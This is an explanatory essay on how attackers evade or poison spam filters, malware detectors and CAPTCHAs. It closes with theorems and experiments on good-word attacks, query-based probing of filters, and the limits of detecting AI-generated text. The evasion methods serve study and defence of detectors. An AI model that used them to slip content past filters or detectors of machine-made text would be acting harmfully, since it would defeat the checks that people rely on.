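# Spam filters, malware detectors and CAPTCHAs: what their contests with attackers suggest about AI detectors

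## How learned detectors work and how attackers respond to them

A spam filter separates unwanted email from wanted email, a malware detector separates harmful software from harmless software, and a CAPTCHA is a test that websites use to tell people from programs. All three are detectors, programs that score an item (an email, a file or a visitor) and block it when the score crosses a threshold. To build most modern detectors, engineers collect examples, label them good or bad, and use a learning algorithm to find which features go with which label, instead of writing the whole scoring rule by hand.

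Hospitals use machine learning in much the same way to read scans, but tumours do not change in response to the software, as spammers' messages do in response to filters. The people and programs that produce items meant to pass a detector (generators) have reacted to detectors since the 1990s, and engineers have reacted to them in turn. These contests are therefore an obvious precedent for a newer one, in which one AI system generates text or images and another checks whether they are machine-made.

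### What each side wants

Spammers want to sell something or defraud someone, and they can succeed even if nearly every message fails. In *A Plan for Spam*, the programmer Paul Graham (2002) estimated that sending a million messages cost about $200 and drew at most 15 responses, compared with 3,000 per million for a mailed catalogue. The filter classifies a message using its words and its headers, which record the servers it passed through. Spam that gets through (a false negative) wastes a second or so of the recipient's time, but a real message that the filter blocks (a false positive) may be a job offer the recipient never learns about.

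A malware writer wants code to run on someone else's machine. A detector can examine the file without running it, or run it in a controlled setting and record what it does. The attacker can change the file freely as long as it still works. *Wild Patterns*, Biggio and Roli's (2017) survey of attacks on machine learning, treats this constraint as part of any realistic attack. Polymorphic malware uses this freedom to produce copies that differ in form but behave alike. Errors do more damage here than in email. One missed file can let an intruder into a whole network, and a false positive on a system file can stop a healthy computer from working.

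The operator of a bot, a program that uses websites automatically, wants many of something that a site gives out one at a time, such as email accounts or concert tickets. A team at Carnegie Mellon University coined the name CAPTCHA in 2000 for puzzles that showed distorted text, and the website judged visitors only by the answer they typed. That detector used no machine learning, but attackers used it in programs that read the text. Later versions compute a risk score from the visitor's behaviour, device and network history. A false negative gives a bot one more account, which matters little until it happens a hundred thousand times. A false positive shuts out a person, and the puzzles take effort even for people who pass.

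### A score and a threshold

Graham's filter is a good one to take apart because the arithmetic fits on a page. It uses a version of naive Bayes, a method that treats each word as a separate piece of evidence:

$$\log\frac{P(\text{spam}\mid w_1,\dots,w_n)}{P(\text{legit}\mid w_1,\dots,w_n)}=\log\frac{P(\text{spam})}{P(\text{legit})}+\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\frac{P(w_i\mid\text{spam})}{P(w_i\mid\text{legit})}$$

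The left side is the log-odds that the message is spam. On the right, the first term reflects how common spam is overall, and each word adds or subtracts a fixed amount. The method is called "naive" because it assumes that words occur independently of each other within spam and within legitimate mail. The filter can work well even though this assumption is false.

This example uses an invented email, "Free watches, click tonight", with invented frequencies and equal amounts of spam and legitimate mail, so the first term is zero.

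| Word | Share of spam containing it | Share of legitimate mail containing it | Ratio | Natural log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| free | 20% | 2% | 10 | +2.30 |
| watches | 4% | 0.2% | 20 | +3.00 |
| click | 40% | 5% | 8 | +2.08 |
| tonight | 0.5% | 5% | 0.1 | −2.30 |

The sum is 5.08, which corresponds to odds of 160 to 1, or a spam probability of 0.994. Graham's filter blocked anything above 0.9, so it would block this message. The earlier learned filter in Sahami, Dumais and colleagues' *A Bayesian Approach to Filtering Junk E-Mail* used a threshold of 0.999, so it would let the message through.

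The choice between those thresholds depends on how bad each kind of error is. If a message has probability *p* of being spam, blocking it has an expected harm of (1 − *p*)C<sub>FP</sub> and delivering it has an expected harm of *p*C<sub>FN</sub>, where C<sub>FP</sub> is the harm of losing a good message (a false positive) and C<sub>FN</sub> is the harm of reading a spam (a false negative). Blocking is better when *p* exceeds C<sub>FP</sub>/(C<sub>FP</sub> + C<sub>FN</sub>). Graham thought that losing a good message was about ten times as bad as receiving a spam, which gives a threshold of 0.91. A threshold of 0.999 implies that it is 999 times as bad.

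Graham trained his filter on about 4,000 spams and 4,000 legitimate messages and scored each new email on the fifteen words whose probabilities were furthest from neutral. He doubled the counts for words in legitimate mail to reduce false positives. He reported missing fewer than 5 spams in 1,000 with no false positives, though he both trained and tested the filter on his own mail. One of his real examples, a business proposal, shows how thin the margin can be. It scored 0.9027, with "madam", "promotion" and "republic" (0.99 each) raising the score and "shortest", "sorry" and several other words typical of his friends' letters lowering it. "Enter" counted heavily towards spam, which Graham admits was a mistake because the message used the word innocently. Without it, the score would have been about 0.49.

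### Rare targets and false alarms

A low base rate, the first term of the formula, can make most of a detector's alarms false even when the detector is accurate. Suppose a company scans a million files, of which 1,000 are malicious. Its detector catches 99% of the malicious files and wrongly flags 1% of the clean ones. It raises 990 correct alarms and 9,990 false ones, so 91% of its alarms are wrong. To make even half the alarms correct, the engineers would have to cut the false positive rate to about 0.1%, the same as the base rate. Axelsson, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, makes this argument about systems that look for break-ins on computer networks, and concludes that the false alarm rate is what limits their performance.

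Spam is usually common, but its base rate varies, which creates a different difficulty. The data-mining researcher Tom Fawcett, in *"In vivo" spam filtering*, written at Hewlett-Packard Laboratories in the early 2000s, found that the daily share of spam in one man's mailbox ranged from 32% to 90% over a month. That swing changes the first term of the formula by 2.95, about as much as the word "watches" adds in the example above. Fawcett was concerned about research practice, because a filter that beats its rival on a collection with 80% spam may lose to it on one with 40%, and the collections that researchers were using ranged from 16.6% to 88.2% spam.

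### Evasion, poisoning and feedback

Because the score is a sum, a sender can bring it down by removing incriminating words or by adding innocent ones. Two more words like "tonight" would take the invented email from 5.08 to 0.47, well under Graham's threshold. This is evasion: the generator changes the item, and the detector stays as it was. Poisoning works on the detector's training data. Many filters retrain on mail that users have marked as spam, so an attacker can send junk stuffed with ordinary words, wait for users to mark it, and let the filter learn that ordinary words are suspicious. Huang, Joseph and colleagues (2011), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, point out why a spammer might want that. Someone whose filter keeps blocking real mail will probably switch it off. They also say, however, that the attacks they knew of against spam filters in actual use were mostly evasion. (Experiments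 with both kinds of attack on Bayesian filters come later.)

Either attack works better with feedback, meaning whatever the generator learns about which attempts passed. Biggio and Roli rank attackers by how much they know, from those with a complete copy of the detector to those who can only submit items and see the verdict. Even this last group can collect data of the same general kind, label it with the detector's verdicts, use it to train a substitute detector, and practise against the substitute. But they still have to know roughly what the detector measures, and Biggio and Roli object to papers that describe such attackers as knowing nothing. For example, padding a malicious file with code that never runs can mislead a detector that examines the file, but not one that monitors the program's behaviour.

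Attackers get feedback more easily in some of these contests than in others. A bot's operator can see at once whether it passed a CAPTCHA. A malware author can often buy the antivirus product and test against it in private. A spammer can open an account with a large mail provider and see whether test messages arrive, but this helps less if every user's filter is different. That is partly why Graham wanted filters trained separately on each person's mail. In his own filter, the word "Lisp", the name of a programming language, worked almost like a password for getting mail through.

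### Drift, and drift that the detector causes

Detectors become less accurate over time even when nobody is attacking them, because the items they classify change and old training data no longer describes them. This is usually called concept drift. Fawcett tested which words in one recipient's 2002 spam appeared significantly more often in a given week than their yearly average. "Nigeria", "Lagos" and "beneficiary" surged together in week 18, with a wave of advance-fee frauds, and "Christmas" surged at the expected time of year. In April 2003, an advertising campaign for playing cards showing "Iraq's Most Wanted" flooded inboxes and then faded, and most of the words peculiar to it soon stopped being useful for identifying spam.

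Fawcett distinguishes changes in spam that have little to do with filters from changes that filters cause. Early spam had subject lines like "MAKE MONEY FAST!", and email programs began to filter on headers. When filters began to scan the message body for telltale phrases, spammers broke up words with stray punctuation and invisible formatting codes. Filters then learned to strip out this clutter and count it as further evidence of spam. Spammers who knew about statistical filters started adding ordinary English words to their messages. Fawcett calls this process co-adaptation and says it was unfamiliar to most people in his field, who were used to mining data that did not react.

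Both kinds of drift look the same on a chart of a filter's declining accuracy, but I would not expect the same response to fix both.

Some fraud trends have nothing to do with filters, and retraining on recent mail catches up with them. But when attackers respond to a filter, they shift toward whatever it handles worst, and each retraining moves that weak spot somewhere else.

Fawcett expected spammers to get around every new technique eventually, because they have a strong interest in making spam indistinguishable from legitimate mail. He suggested that engineers might hide their methods, use deception themselves, or release updates faster. Graham was more hopeful. After retraining, a filter can treat some disguises as evidence of spam. A deliberately misspelt word almost never occurs in legitimate mail, so it counts against the sender more than the correct spelling did. Spammers also still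 have to deliver a sales pitch, and Graham guessed that filters would reduce it to a bland sentence and a link, which would sell far less. He also calculated that a filter stopping 95% of spam multiplies the cost of reaching a given audience by twenty. The two disagreed largely about how much disguising spam hurts the spammer, a question that formal models of the contest address.

### The score as a target

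This is an example of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it". In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) describe a regulator who cares about a goal *G*, can measure only a proxy *M*, and permits whatever scores above a cutoff *c*. For a spam filter, *G* is whether a message is legitimate, *M* is the filter's estimate that it is, and *c* is the threshold. In their adversarial case, another agent with different aims knows that the regulator will select on *M* and acts accordingly. In their simple model, *M* = *G* + *X*, where *X* is anything that raises the score without serving the goal, and the opponent raises *X*. The word "tonight" was good evidence of honest mail only while the people writing it had no filter in mind. A companion paper,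 *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (Manheim, 2018), distinguishes opponents who look for cases that the victim's model handles badly from opponents who plant false evidence in its training data. This is close to the distinction between evasion and poisoning. Neither paper says how far the proxy will collapse in a given contest, which depends on how easily the opponent can raise *X* while the spam still sells or the malware still runs.

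### Kinds of evidence

Formal models can prove what follows from assumptions about what an attacker knows and the resources an attack requires, but the conclusions are only as good as those assumptions. Laboratory attacks show that a particular trick works on a particular detector, but provide little evidence about whether real attackers would use it. Huang and colleagues, for example, studied poisoning because they found it more compelling, while observing that real spammers mostly did something else. Surveys and user studies record what practitioners have encountered and what ordinary people tolerate, but the results depend on who agrees to answer.

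Records from detectors in use come closest to showing whether defenders or attackers are ahead, but they are incomplete and sometimes unrepresentative. A mail provider can count the messages its filter blocked much more easily than the spam it missed. Public spam archives often come from people who run whole sites, some of whom plant addresses to attract spam, so the archives probably hold more spam than an ordinary user receives. One archive that Fawcett examined shows a large drop in spam around the middle of 2002 because its owner had deleted some old mail accounts.

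## What theory proves about detection against an opponent

The oldest theorem about these contests, which the computer scientist Fred Cohen proved in 1984, is that no program can tell every virus from every harmless program without making a mistake. The theorem limits practical malware detectors much less than it seems to.

### No program can identify every virus

Cohen (1984), in *Cure of Computer Viruses*, defines a virus by its behavior, as a program that infects other programs by changing them to include a copy of itself. The copy may differ from the original.

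1. Suppose someone has written a perfect detector, D. It examines any program and always returns an answer: "virus" if the program infects others, "not a virus" if it doesn't.
2. An attacker writes a new program, CV (for "contradictory virus"), which contains D and starts by running D on CV's own code.
3. If D returns "virus", CV infects nothing. It is therefore not a virus, and D was wrong.
4. If D returns "not a virus", CV infects other programs. It is therefore a virus, and D was wrong again.
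5. D is wrong about CV either way, so a perfect detector cannot exist.

Journault, Lafourcade and colleagues, who designed an activity for teaching the proof, note that it is similar to Alan Turing's 1936 proof that no program can decide, for every program, whether that program will ever stop running.

Cohen used the same trick to show that no checker can always tell whether two programs are the same virus in different forms, a question that matters for polymorphic malware. Suppose two versions of a virus each run a supposedly perfect equivalence checker on the pair. If the checker reports that they are equivalent, one prints 1 and the other prints 0, so they differ. If it reports that they are different, neither prints anything, so they behave identically. The difficulty remains when a detector watches what a program does instead of reading its code. A compiler (a program that translates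 source code into runnable software) counts as a virus under Cohen's definition when it compiles a new version of itself. Whether it spreads anything harmful depends on its input, so the detector has to judge the input by its appearance.

The theorem does not determine how often a detector errs. Every detector gets some program wrong, but a detector could fail on CV and similar programs and still be right about every file anyone has ever received. The theorem also doesn't determine the type of error. The mistake in step 3 is a false positive on a program that carries infection code but doesn't use it, and blocking that program would harm nobody. A detector can avoid false negatives entirely by blocking everything.

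Cohen concluded that engineers can write a detector for any particular virus, but an attacker can write a virus that gets past any particular detector. In his example, the detector looks for the number 1234567 in a program's first line, and the attacker changes the line to 123456. He suggested accepting some false alarms and some missed viruses in order to catch many others, for instance by flagging requests that normal programs rarely make. An attacker who knew the threshold for flagging could keep a virus below it, but the virus might then spread more slowly. Evans (2017) also argues in *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection* that the impossibility result doesn't make detection hopeless.

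### A game between a spammer and a filter

Predicting error rates requires a model of what each side wants and what it gives up with each move. Graham and Fawcett disagreed about how much a spammer loses by disguising a message. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) represents that loss as a number in a game between a filter designer and a spammer. The designer chooses a filter, and the spammer chooses how to alter each spam before sending it but cannot alter legitimate mail.

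In their experiments the spammer earns 20 for each spam that gets through and nothing for one that the filter blocks. In the simplest version, each word that the spammer adds costs 1. The engineer earns 1 for every message that the filter classifies correctly and loses 1 for every spam that it misses. Blocking a legitimate message costs the engineer 10, 100 or 1,000, depending on the run. (The model can also charge the engineer for measuring a feature, but reading a word in an email is almost free.)

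The spammer moves first, against an ordinary naive Bayes filter, and looks for the cheapest disguise:

$$\min_{S}\sum_{i\in S}W_i\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_{i\in S}\Delta_i\ge\text{gap}$$

Here *S* is a set of changes, *W<sub>i</sub>* is the cost of change *i*, Δ<sub>*i*</sub> is how much that change lowers the log-odds of spam, and the gap is how far the message's score is above the threshold. The spammer uses the lowest-cost disguise if its cost is less than the 20 it would earn, and otherwise sends the original message.

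The invented email about watches scored 2.88 above Graham's threshold in log-odds and needed two added words like "tonight" to get through. Suppose the spammer assigns a penalty of 1 to each added word and 5 to replacing "watches" with a neutral word, because fewer readers will understand what is for sale. The replacement lowers the score by 3.00, so either disguise would work, but the spammer adds the two words because their total penalty is only 2. With thousands of words to choose from, finding the exact set of changes with the lowest penalty is computationally hard, but Dalvi and colleagues found that rounding the scores makes it manageable.

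Then the engineer replies. Knowing the spammer's costs and earnings, the engineer can work out which original spams the spammer would have turned into the message that has just arrived. The new filter adds up their probabilities:

$$P_A(x'\mid\text{spam})=\sum_{x:\,A(x)=x'}P(x\mid\text{spam})$$

where *A*(*x*) is whatever the spammer sends in place of *x*. The filter uses this total where naive Bayes would use the probability of the message as it stands. A message that sits just under the old threshold with a couple of very innocent words in it now looks suspicious, because it is exactly what a disguised spam would look like.

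Dalvi and colleagues tested both filters on 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages. These are the results when blocking a legitimate message carries a penalty of 10.

| What the spammer does | Spams that naive Bayes missed | Spams that the new filter missed |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 94 | (not tested) |
| Adds words, at a fixed cost per word | 481 | 93 |
| Adds words, at a cost per letter | 477 | 94 |
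| Swaps words for synonyms | 408 | 164 |

Adding words to spam made naive Bayes miss all of it, up from a fifth, and the engineer's new filter brought the miss rate almost exactly back to where it started. Substituting synonyms did less harm, but the new filter recovered less of the loss, probably because synonyms replace the words that identify a message as spam, while added words leave them in place.

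The new filter also produced fewer false positives than naive Bayes, which had two. It had one when spammers substituted synonyms and none when they added words. A competent spammer would have disguised any spam that scored above the old threshold, so an undisguised message above it is probably legitimate. But under the same formula, undisguised spam from a lazy spammer would get a spam probability of zero whenever an easy disguise for it existed, and the filter would deliver it.

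### Full knowledge and the later moves

The lazy spammer is one example of how the analysis can fail when its assumptions are wrong. Dalvi and colleagues assume that the spammer knows the weight of every word in the filter, that the engineer knows what the spammer earns and what each change costs, and that the engineer learned the weights from mail nobody had tampered with. They thought each side could roughly guess the other's numbers in practice, and left the effects of bad guesses to later work. But an engineer who overestimates what spammers will pay for a disguise will treat too many legitimate messages as disguised spam, and one who underestimates it will miss the more expensive disguises.

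The order of play also matters. In the table above, the spammer is attacking a filter that the engineer has already replaced, so it isn't surprising that the engineer, who moves last, does well.

Dalvi and colleagues then ran the game over repeated rounds. In each round, the spammer used the current filter's verdicts to train a naive Bayes imitation of it, then found the smallest changes that would get spam past the imitation. The adversary-aware filter beat the ordinary one in every round, but the contest never settled. In the harshest version, the engineer's utility alternated between two values. When spammers pad their messages with a set of innocent words, those words become common in spam, and the retrained filter stops treating them as innocent. The spammers then switch to other words. Once the old words disappear from spam, the filter treats them as innocent again, and spammers return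 to them a round later.

A Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies that neither player wants to abandon, exists in one special case, where every change the attacker could make either costs one unit or is impossible. Dalvi and colleagues did not settle whether one exists in general. Computing an equilibrium is normally infeasible, because the number of possible filters grows so fast with the number of features. An equilibrium strategy is also a plan for facing an opponent who plays perfectly.

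### How many test messages an attacker needs

In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek (2005) objected that spammers almost never know a filter's weights. The attacker in their model can only submit messages and see whether the filter blocks them, which is the weakest form of feedback in Biggio and Roli's ranking. The attacker starts with an ideal message (the best sales pitch), a penalty for each departure from it, one message that the filter blocks and one that it delivers. The attacker then tries to find a message that gets through with a low total penalty, without learning the whole filter.

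A linear filter, such as naive Bayes, adds up weighted features. The number of queries an attacker needs against such a filter grows only polynomially with the number of features, while trying every combination of features would take exponentially many.

For continuous features, the procedure first moves the blocked example towards the delivered one until the verdict flips, which identifies one feature that affects the score. Further tests compare the other features' effects with that one's. The attacker can then get as close as they like to the disguise that takes the least effort, which changes only the feature that lowers the score most for the effort of changing it.

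Features that are either present or absent, like words, make the attacker's task harder. Lowd and Meek prove that determining whether a given word can ever affect the verdict is NP-complete, so nobody knows an efficient method and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. If every change counts equally, the attacker can still find a disguise with at most twice the minimum number of changes. The attacker starts from the delivered message and keeps removing unnecessary changes and replacing two changes with one until neither is possible. If a disguise with fewer than half as many changes existed, at least one of its changes would lower the spam score more than the two weakest changes in the current disguise combined, and the attacker would already have made that swap.

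Lowd and Meek then measured how many queries the attack takes in practice. They trained two linear filters on 500,000 Hotmail messages labelled by their recipients, and ran the attack 1,000 times for each combination of filter and word list. Against naive Bayes, a typical attack took 261,000 queries with a dictionary of 23,000 words and 25,000 with only the 1,000 most common words. Against the other filter, which used maximum entropy, it took 119,000 queries with the full dictionary and 10,000 with the shorter list. More than half of the disguises needed at most 17% more changes than the minimum, and the worst needed 50% more, well within the factor of two. These figures exclude the runs in which the attacker never found a starting point, which were 16.3% of runs against naive Bayes and 27.6% against maximum entropy.

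A malware author testing in private can easily make 25,000 queries, but a spammer has to hope that the mail provider neither notices that many test messages nor retrains its filter in the meantime. Lowd and Meek list the frequently retrained filter as an open question. They say that an attacker who knows something about email can succeed with far fewer queries, which they showed in separate experiments that added words to messages.

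Some detectors resist this kind of attack. Lowd and Meek describe one that passes exactly two items and blocks everything else. An attacker who has one of the two items can find the other only by luck or an exponentially long search. Such a detector is an extreme version of a list of approved senders, and it would be useless for ordinary email.

### A broken CAPTCHA as a gain

*CAPTCHA* (von Ahn, Blum and colleagues, 2003) gave the attacker even more information than Dalvi and colleagues did. In its definition, the test's code is public, and the only secret is the random choice of each puzzle.

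"CAPTCHA: Using Hard AI Problems for Security" argues that no one can prove that programs will fail a test that people pass, because from a mechanistic point of view the human brain is a program and it passes. The paper instead borrows a kind of argument from cryptography. Cryptographers cannot prove that factoring large numbers is hard, but they can prove that anyone who breaks a certain code could also factor large numbers. Similarly, the paper counts a test as a CAPTCHA if most people pass it and if anyone with a program that passes too often could use that program to solve an AI problem that researchers agree is hard.

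Von Ahn and colleagues call a CAPTCHA a "win-win situation" because either nobody breaks it, and websites can tell people from programs, or somebody does, and a useful AI problem has been solved. The argument requires that the problem be useful and that the CAPTCHA's code be public. They imagine a test that takes paragraphs from a secret book and asks whether they make sense. Someone who obtained the book could pass without advancing AI.

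The owner of a free email service benefits only if the CAPTCHA holds. If it breaks, the owner has a hundred thousand fake accounts, and the benefit goes to whoever wanted software that reads distorted text. They benefit only if the attacker publishes the method, and a spammer with a working program has good reason to keep it secret. An attacker can also get in by paying people to solve the puzzles, which doesn't solve any AI problem.

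One of the two remedies von Ahn and colleagues offer a CAPTCHA's owner is to switch to a different problem once somebody has solved the current one. This is easier than replacing a broken code, because a CAPTCHA only has to work for the few minutes in which somebody is answering it, while an encrypted message may have to stay secret for years. But a computer must be able to generate the new puzzle along with its answer, and people must be able to solve it in seconds. Such puzzles may run out, and von Ahn and colleagues mention that many AI researchers expect every hard AI problem to be solved eventually.

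The other remedy is repetition. If the best program passes 10% of the time, asking for two passes in a row reduces that to 1%. This works well while the gap between people and programs is wide, but no number of puzzles will help if programs do as well as people. The gap could become narrow. *Video CAPTCHAs*, a later proposal for a replacement test, mentions reported break rates as high as 60% for Hotmail's puzzles and says many users found such tests frustrating. Suppose people pass 90% of the time and programs 60%. To admit about 95% of people and stop about 95% of programs, the owner would have to set 20 puzzles and require at least 16 correct answers, and few people would sit through that for an email account.

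### A ceiling on every detector

The theory of detecting AI-generated text also centers on how far apart the two sources are. *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) derives a limit that applies to every possible detector and uses two measures.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarises a detector's performance across all thresholds. It is the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen AI text a higher score than a randomly chosen human text, counting a tie as half. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.

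Total variation distance (TV) measures how different two sources of text are, here a model and a human. For any set of texts, each source has some probability of producing a text in that set. TV is the largest difference between the two probabilities over all possible sets. It is 0 when the sources are identical and 1 when no text could come from both.

The limit is

$$\text{AUROC}\le\frac12+\text{TV}-\frac{\text{TV}^2}{2}$$

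and the reasoning behind it is short. The texts that a detector flags at a given threshold form a set, so the share of AI texts it catches can exceed the share of human texts it wrongly flags by at most TV. Drawing that limit for every false positive rate from 0 to 1 and taking the area underneath gives the formula.

With TV at 0.1, the best possible AUROC is 0.5 + 0.1 − 0.005 = 0.595, barely better than guessing. With TV at 0.5, it is 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.125 = 0.875, but a detector that may wrongly flag only 1% of human texts could still catch at most 51% of AI texts. Sadasivan and colleagues point out that catching 90% at that false positive rate would require a TV of at least 0.89. *Who Wrote This?* (Schnell, 2026) gives the equivalent limit for errors. When human and AI texts are equally common, no detector can have an average error below ½(1 − TV), which is 45% when TV is 0.1 and 25% when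 it is 0.5.

These results don't establish the actual value of TV. To argue that detection will get harder, Sadasivan and colleagues add the assumption that more advanced models imitate human text more closely and so reduce TV. They call a precise analysis of this assumption difficult, and their evidence for it is modest. In one experiment, larger neural networks more closely matched an artificial source of three-token sequences. In the other, the estimated distance between web text and the output of GPT-2, a 2019 language model, fell as the model got bigger. To make this estimate, they had to sort GPT-2's vocabulary into five groups and compare sequences of groups instead of words. Grouping words can reduce the measured distance between two sources but never increase it, so the true distances could be much larger than the estimates and may not have fallen in the same way.

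The bound holds for any two sources, including spam and legitimate mail. But a spam message has to sell something and a virus has to infect something, which limits how closely they can resemble legitimate mail and software, whereas a model that only has to produce human-sounding text has no such constraint.

### Many samples from one source

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, accept the bound and change what the detector gets to see. Someone checking whether a social media account is a bot can read hundreds of its posts. If the posts are independent and all come from the same source, the relevant TV is the distance between whole collections of posts, and it approaches 1 exponentially fast as the collection grows. Reaching a given AUROC takes a number of samples on the order of 1/TV², so halving the distance roughly quadruples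 the reading. (Fewer will do if one source sometimes produces text that the other never would.)

Suppose, as an invented example, that 55% of a model's posts and 45% of people's posts contain a certain phrase, and they differ in no other way. The total variation distance (TV) is 0.1, and a detector that sees one post will be wrong 45% of the time. If it counts the phrase across 100 posts and guesses "model" when more than half contain it, it will be wrong about 16% of the time. With 400 posts, the error falls to about 2%. The same arithmetic applies to repeated CAPTCHAs, and von Ahn and colleagues' formula for the number of puzzles also has the square of the gap in its denominator.

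Sentences in one document are usually related, and Chakraborty and colleagues show that this dependence raises the number of samples required. In their tests with models available in 2023, detectors did better with longer texts, or with two texts instead of one.

Schnell sees no contradiction between the two papers, because Sadasivan and colleagues describe what happens when the sources move closer together, and Chakraborty and colleagues describe how much evidence a detector needs to exploit the remaining distance. That seems right, but the reply is much more useful to a social media company than to a teacher with one essay. A bot operator can also deprive the detector of a large collection from a single source by spreading posts over many accounts or mixing in some that a person wrote.

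Detectors would face another difficulty even without an opponent. Schnell stresses that there is no single distribution of human writing, since a novelist and a scientist writing in a second language write very differently. Suppose a woman happens to use the turn of phrase in 55% of her posts. After one post, the detector's verdict on her is little better than a guess, but after 400 it will classify her as a machine with near certainty. The extra posts only show more clearly that she differs from the average person, which is not quite the same as showing that a machine wrote them.

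Schnell suggests using different evidence. A teacher can ask a student to explain or extend an argument, base each question on the last answer, and look for questions that someone who understood the essay would answer differently from someone who didn't. A detector that receives only the finished text cannot ask questions.

### The assumption that decides each result

An engineer who wants to know whether one of these theorems applies to a particular detector should check its deciding assumption first.

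| Result | Deciding assumption |
|---|---|
| Cohen: no perfect virus detector | The detector may never make an error of either kind |
| Dalvi and colleagues: the filter recovers from disguised spam | Each side knows the other's costs and payoffs, and the engineer moves last |
| Lowd and Meek: a near-cheapest disguise takes polynomially many queries | The filter is linear and stays fixed while the attacker tests it |
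| Von Ahn and colleagues: a broken CAPTCHA is still a gain | Breaking it requires solving a useful AI problem, and a gain to AI research counts even when the website loses |
| Sadasivan and colleagues: detection gets harder as models improve | Better models bring TV down for the evidence that the detector sees |
| Chakraborty and colleagues: many samples restore detection | The samples share one source, and the detector has the right picture of both sources |

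## Experiments on evading and poisoning spam filters

Most early experiments on spam filters tested only one trick, adding words that are common in legitimate mail and rare in spam. The invented email "Free watches, click tonight" scored 5.08, and Graham's filter blocked anything above 2.20 on that scale. The sender could add "lunch", which appears in 0.4% of spam and 4% of legitimate mail, and "Thursday", which appears in 1% of spam and 5% of legitimate mail. These words would lower the score to about 1.2, a spam probability of 0.76, and the filter would deliver the message.

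The sender still has to find out which words get spam past the filter. A passive attacker gets no feedback and has to guess, while an active attacker sends test messages and learns which ones arrived.

### Guessing without feedback

John Graham-Cumming, who wrote a free filter called POPFile, attacked his own program and presented the results at a conference at MIT in 2004. In the passive test he added random words to a short spam. POPFile delivered only 0.04% of the altered messages, as Graham-Cumming (2006) recounts in *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?*

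Other filters gave different results. In *On Attacking Statistical Spam Filters*, Wittel and Wu trained two filters, SpamBayes and CRM114, on 3,000 spams and 3,000 legitimate messages from public archives. To test them, they added between 10 and 400 words to one short advertisement for a spyware remover, making 1,000 versions at each length. CRM114 blocked every version. SpamBayes, which sorts mail into spam, legitimate and "unsure", did much worse, especially when the added words came from a list of common English words instead of a dictionary. The table shows SpamBayes's verdicts per 1,000 messages.

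| Words added | Dictionary words: unsure | Dictionary words: legitimate | Common words: unsure | Common words: legitimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 516 | 0 | 984 | 0 |
| 100 | 978 | 0 | 57 | 943 |
| 200 | 731 | 269 | 0 | 1,000 |
| 400 | 142 | 858 | 0 | 1,000 |

Graham-Cumming later summarised this by saying that 50 common words were enough to get past SpamBayes, which is true only if "unsure" counts as getting past. Training SpamBayes on the original advertisement helped a little, reducing the number of versions that passed with 100 common words added from 943 to 735. But every version came from the same spam, which had hardly any header. Critics pointed out that filters normally take much of their evidence from headers, so SpamBayes may have been harder to evade in normal use.

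In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, Lowd and Meek again attacked naive Bayes and maximum-entropy filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages. They estimated how many words a spammer would have to add to get half of the currently blocked spam through. Random dictionary words raised the spam score, because spammers had been padding their messages with such words for some time and an unusual word had become slightly better evidence of spam than of legitimate mail. Words that are frequent in news, books, speech or online discussion lowered the score, but a spammer would have needed to add between 845 and 2,110 of them.

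The best passive method chose words that were more common in ordinary English than in a public archive of spam. It needed 112 words against naive Bayes and 149 against maximum entropy. Those figures make the attack look easier than it would be, because each comes from the best of the four sources of ordinary English that Lowd and Meek tried, and an attacker without feedback can't tell which source to use. With the source that worked best against naive Bayes, the method needed 735 words against maximum entropy, and with the one that worked best against maximum entropy, it needed 257 against naive Bayes.

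### Learning the words from the filter

In his active test, Graham-Cumming sent himself the same spam 10,000 times with different random words in each copy. Each copy contained a web bug, a hidden image that the recipient's email program fetches from the sender's server when it displays the message. He used the fetches to see which copies had got through, then trained a second filter on the results to identify the words that helped. This gave him a small set that could get a spam past POPFile.

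The set of words included "Berkshire" and "Marriott". The programmer Tim Peters guessed that Graham-Cumming had attended a conference in Berkshire and stayed at a Marriott hotel. Peters (2004), in the mailing-list thread *spam classification breaker*, thought this showed why personal filters are hard to beat, since a spammer would need thousands of messages to learn words that work on one person. Graham's argument that spammers had no way at all of finding a recipient's private vocabulary was too strong. Graham-Cumming (2004), replying in the same thread, reported that he had also looked at uncommon words on web pages near his own email address, and that his filter rated about 40% of them as purely legitimate. This worked less well than sending the 10,000 messages but required no test messages.

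Lowd and Meek automated the active attack. Their program looks for two nearly identical messages, one that the filter blocks and one that it lets through, then uses that pair to test other words one at a time. One version stops as soon as it has enough good words, and a slower one searches for the strongest. The table gives the number of added words needed to get half of the blocked spam through, with the number of test messages in brackets.

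| Attack | Naive Bayes | Maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Passive, best list | 112 (0) | 149 (0) |
| Active, first good words found | 59 (3,083) | 20 (4,262) |
| Active, strongest words | 29 (61,982) | 9 (68,987) |

In ordinary use, the maximum-entropy filter missed 31% fewer spams than the naive Bayes filter. It was also slightly harder to beat when attackers had to guess which words to add. But it was much easier to beat when they could get feedback from the filter, because it gives a few words very large weights. Adding the word it weighted most heavily towards legitimate mail moved the typical blocked spam 63% of the way to getting through, compared with 13% for naive Bayes. Lowd and Meek trained another version that penalised large weights more heavily. Attackers then needed 60% to 100% more words, but the filter was still more vulnerable than naive Bayes.

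Whether 60,000 test messages are worth sending depends on how many people are behind the filter. Lowd and Meek thought that 100,000 would be reasonable for a spammer who then gets 10 million emails through, and that even 10,000 might be too many against a filter that protects 1,000 accounts. (Their formal result on the number of queries, described earlier, concerns the related problem of getting one message through with the fewest changes.)

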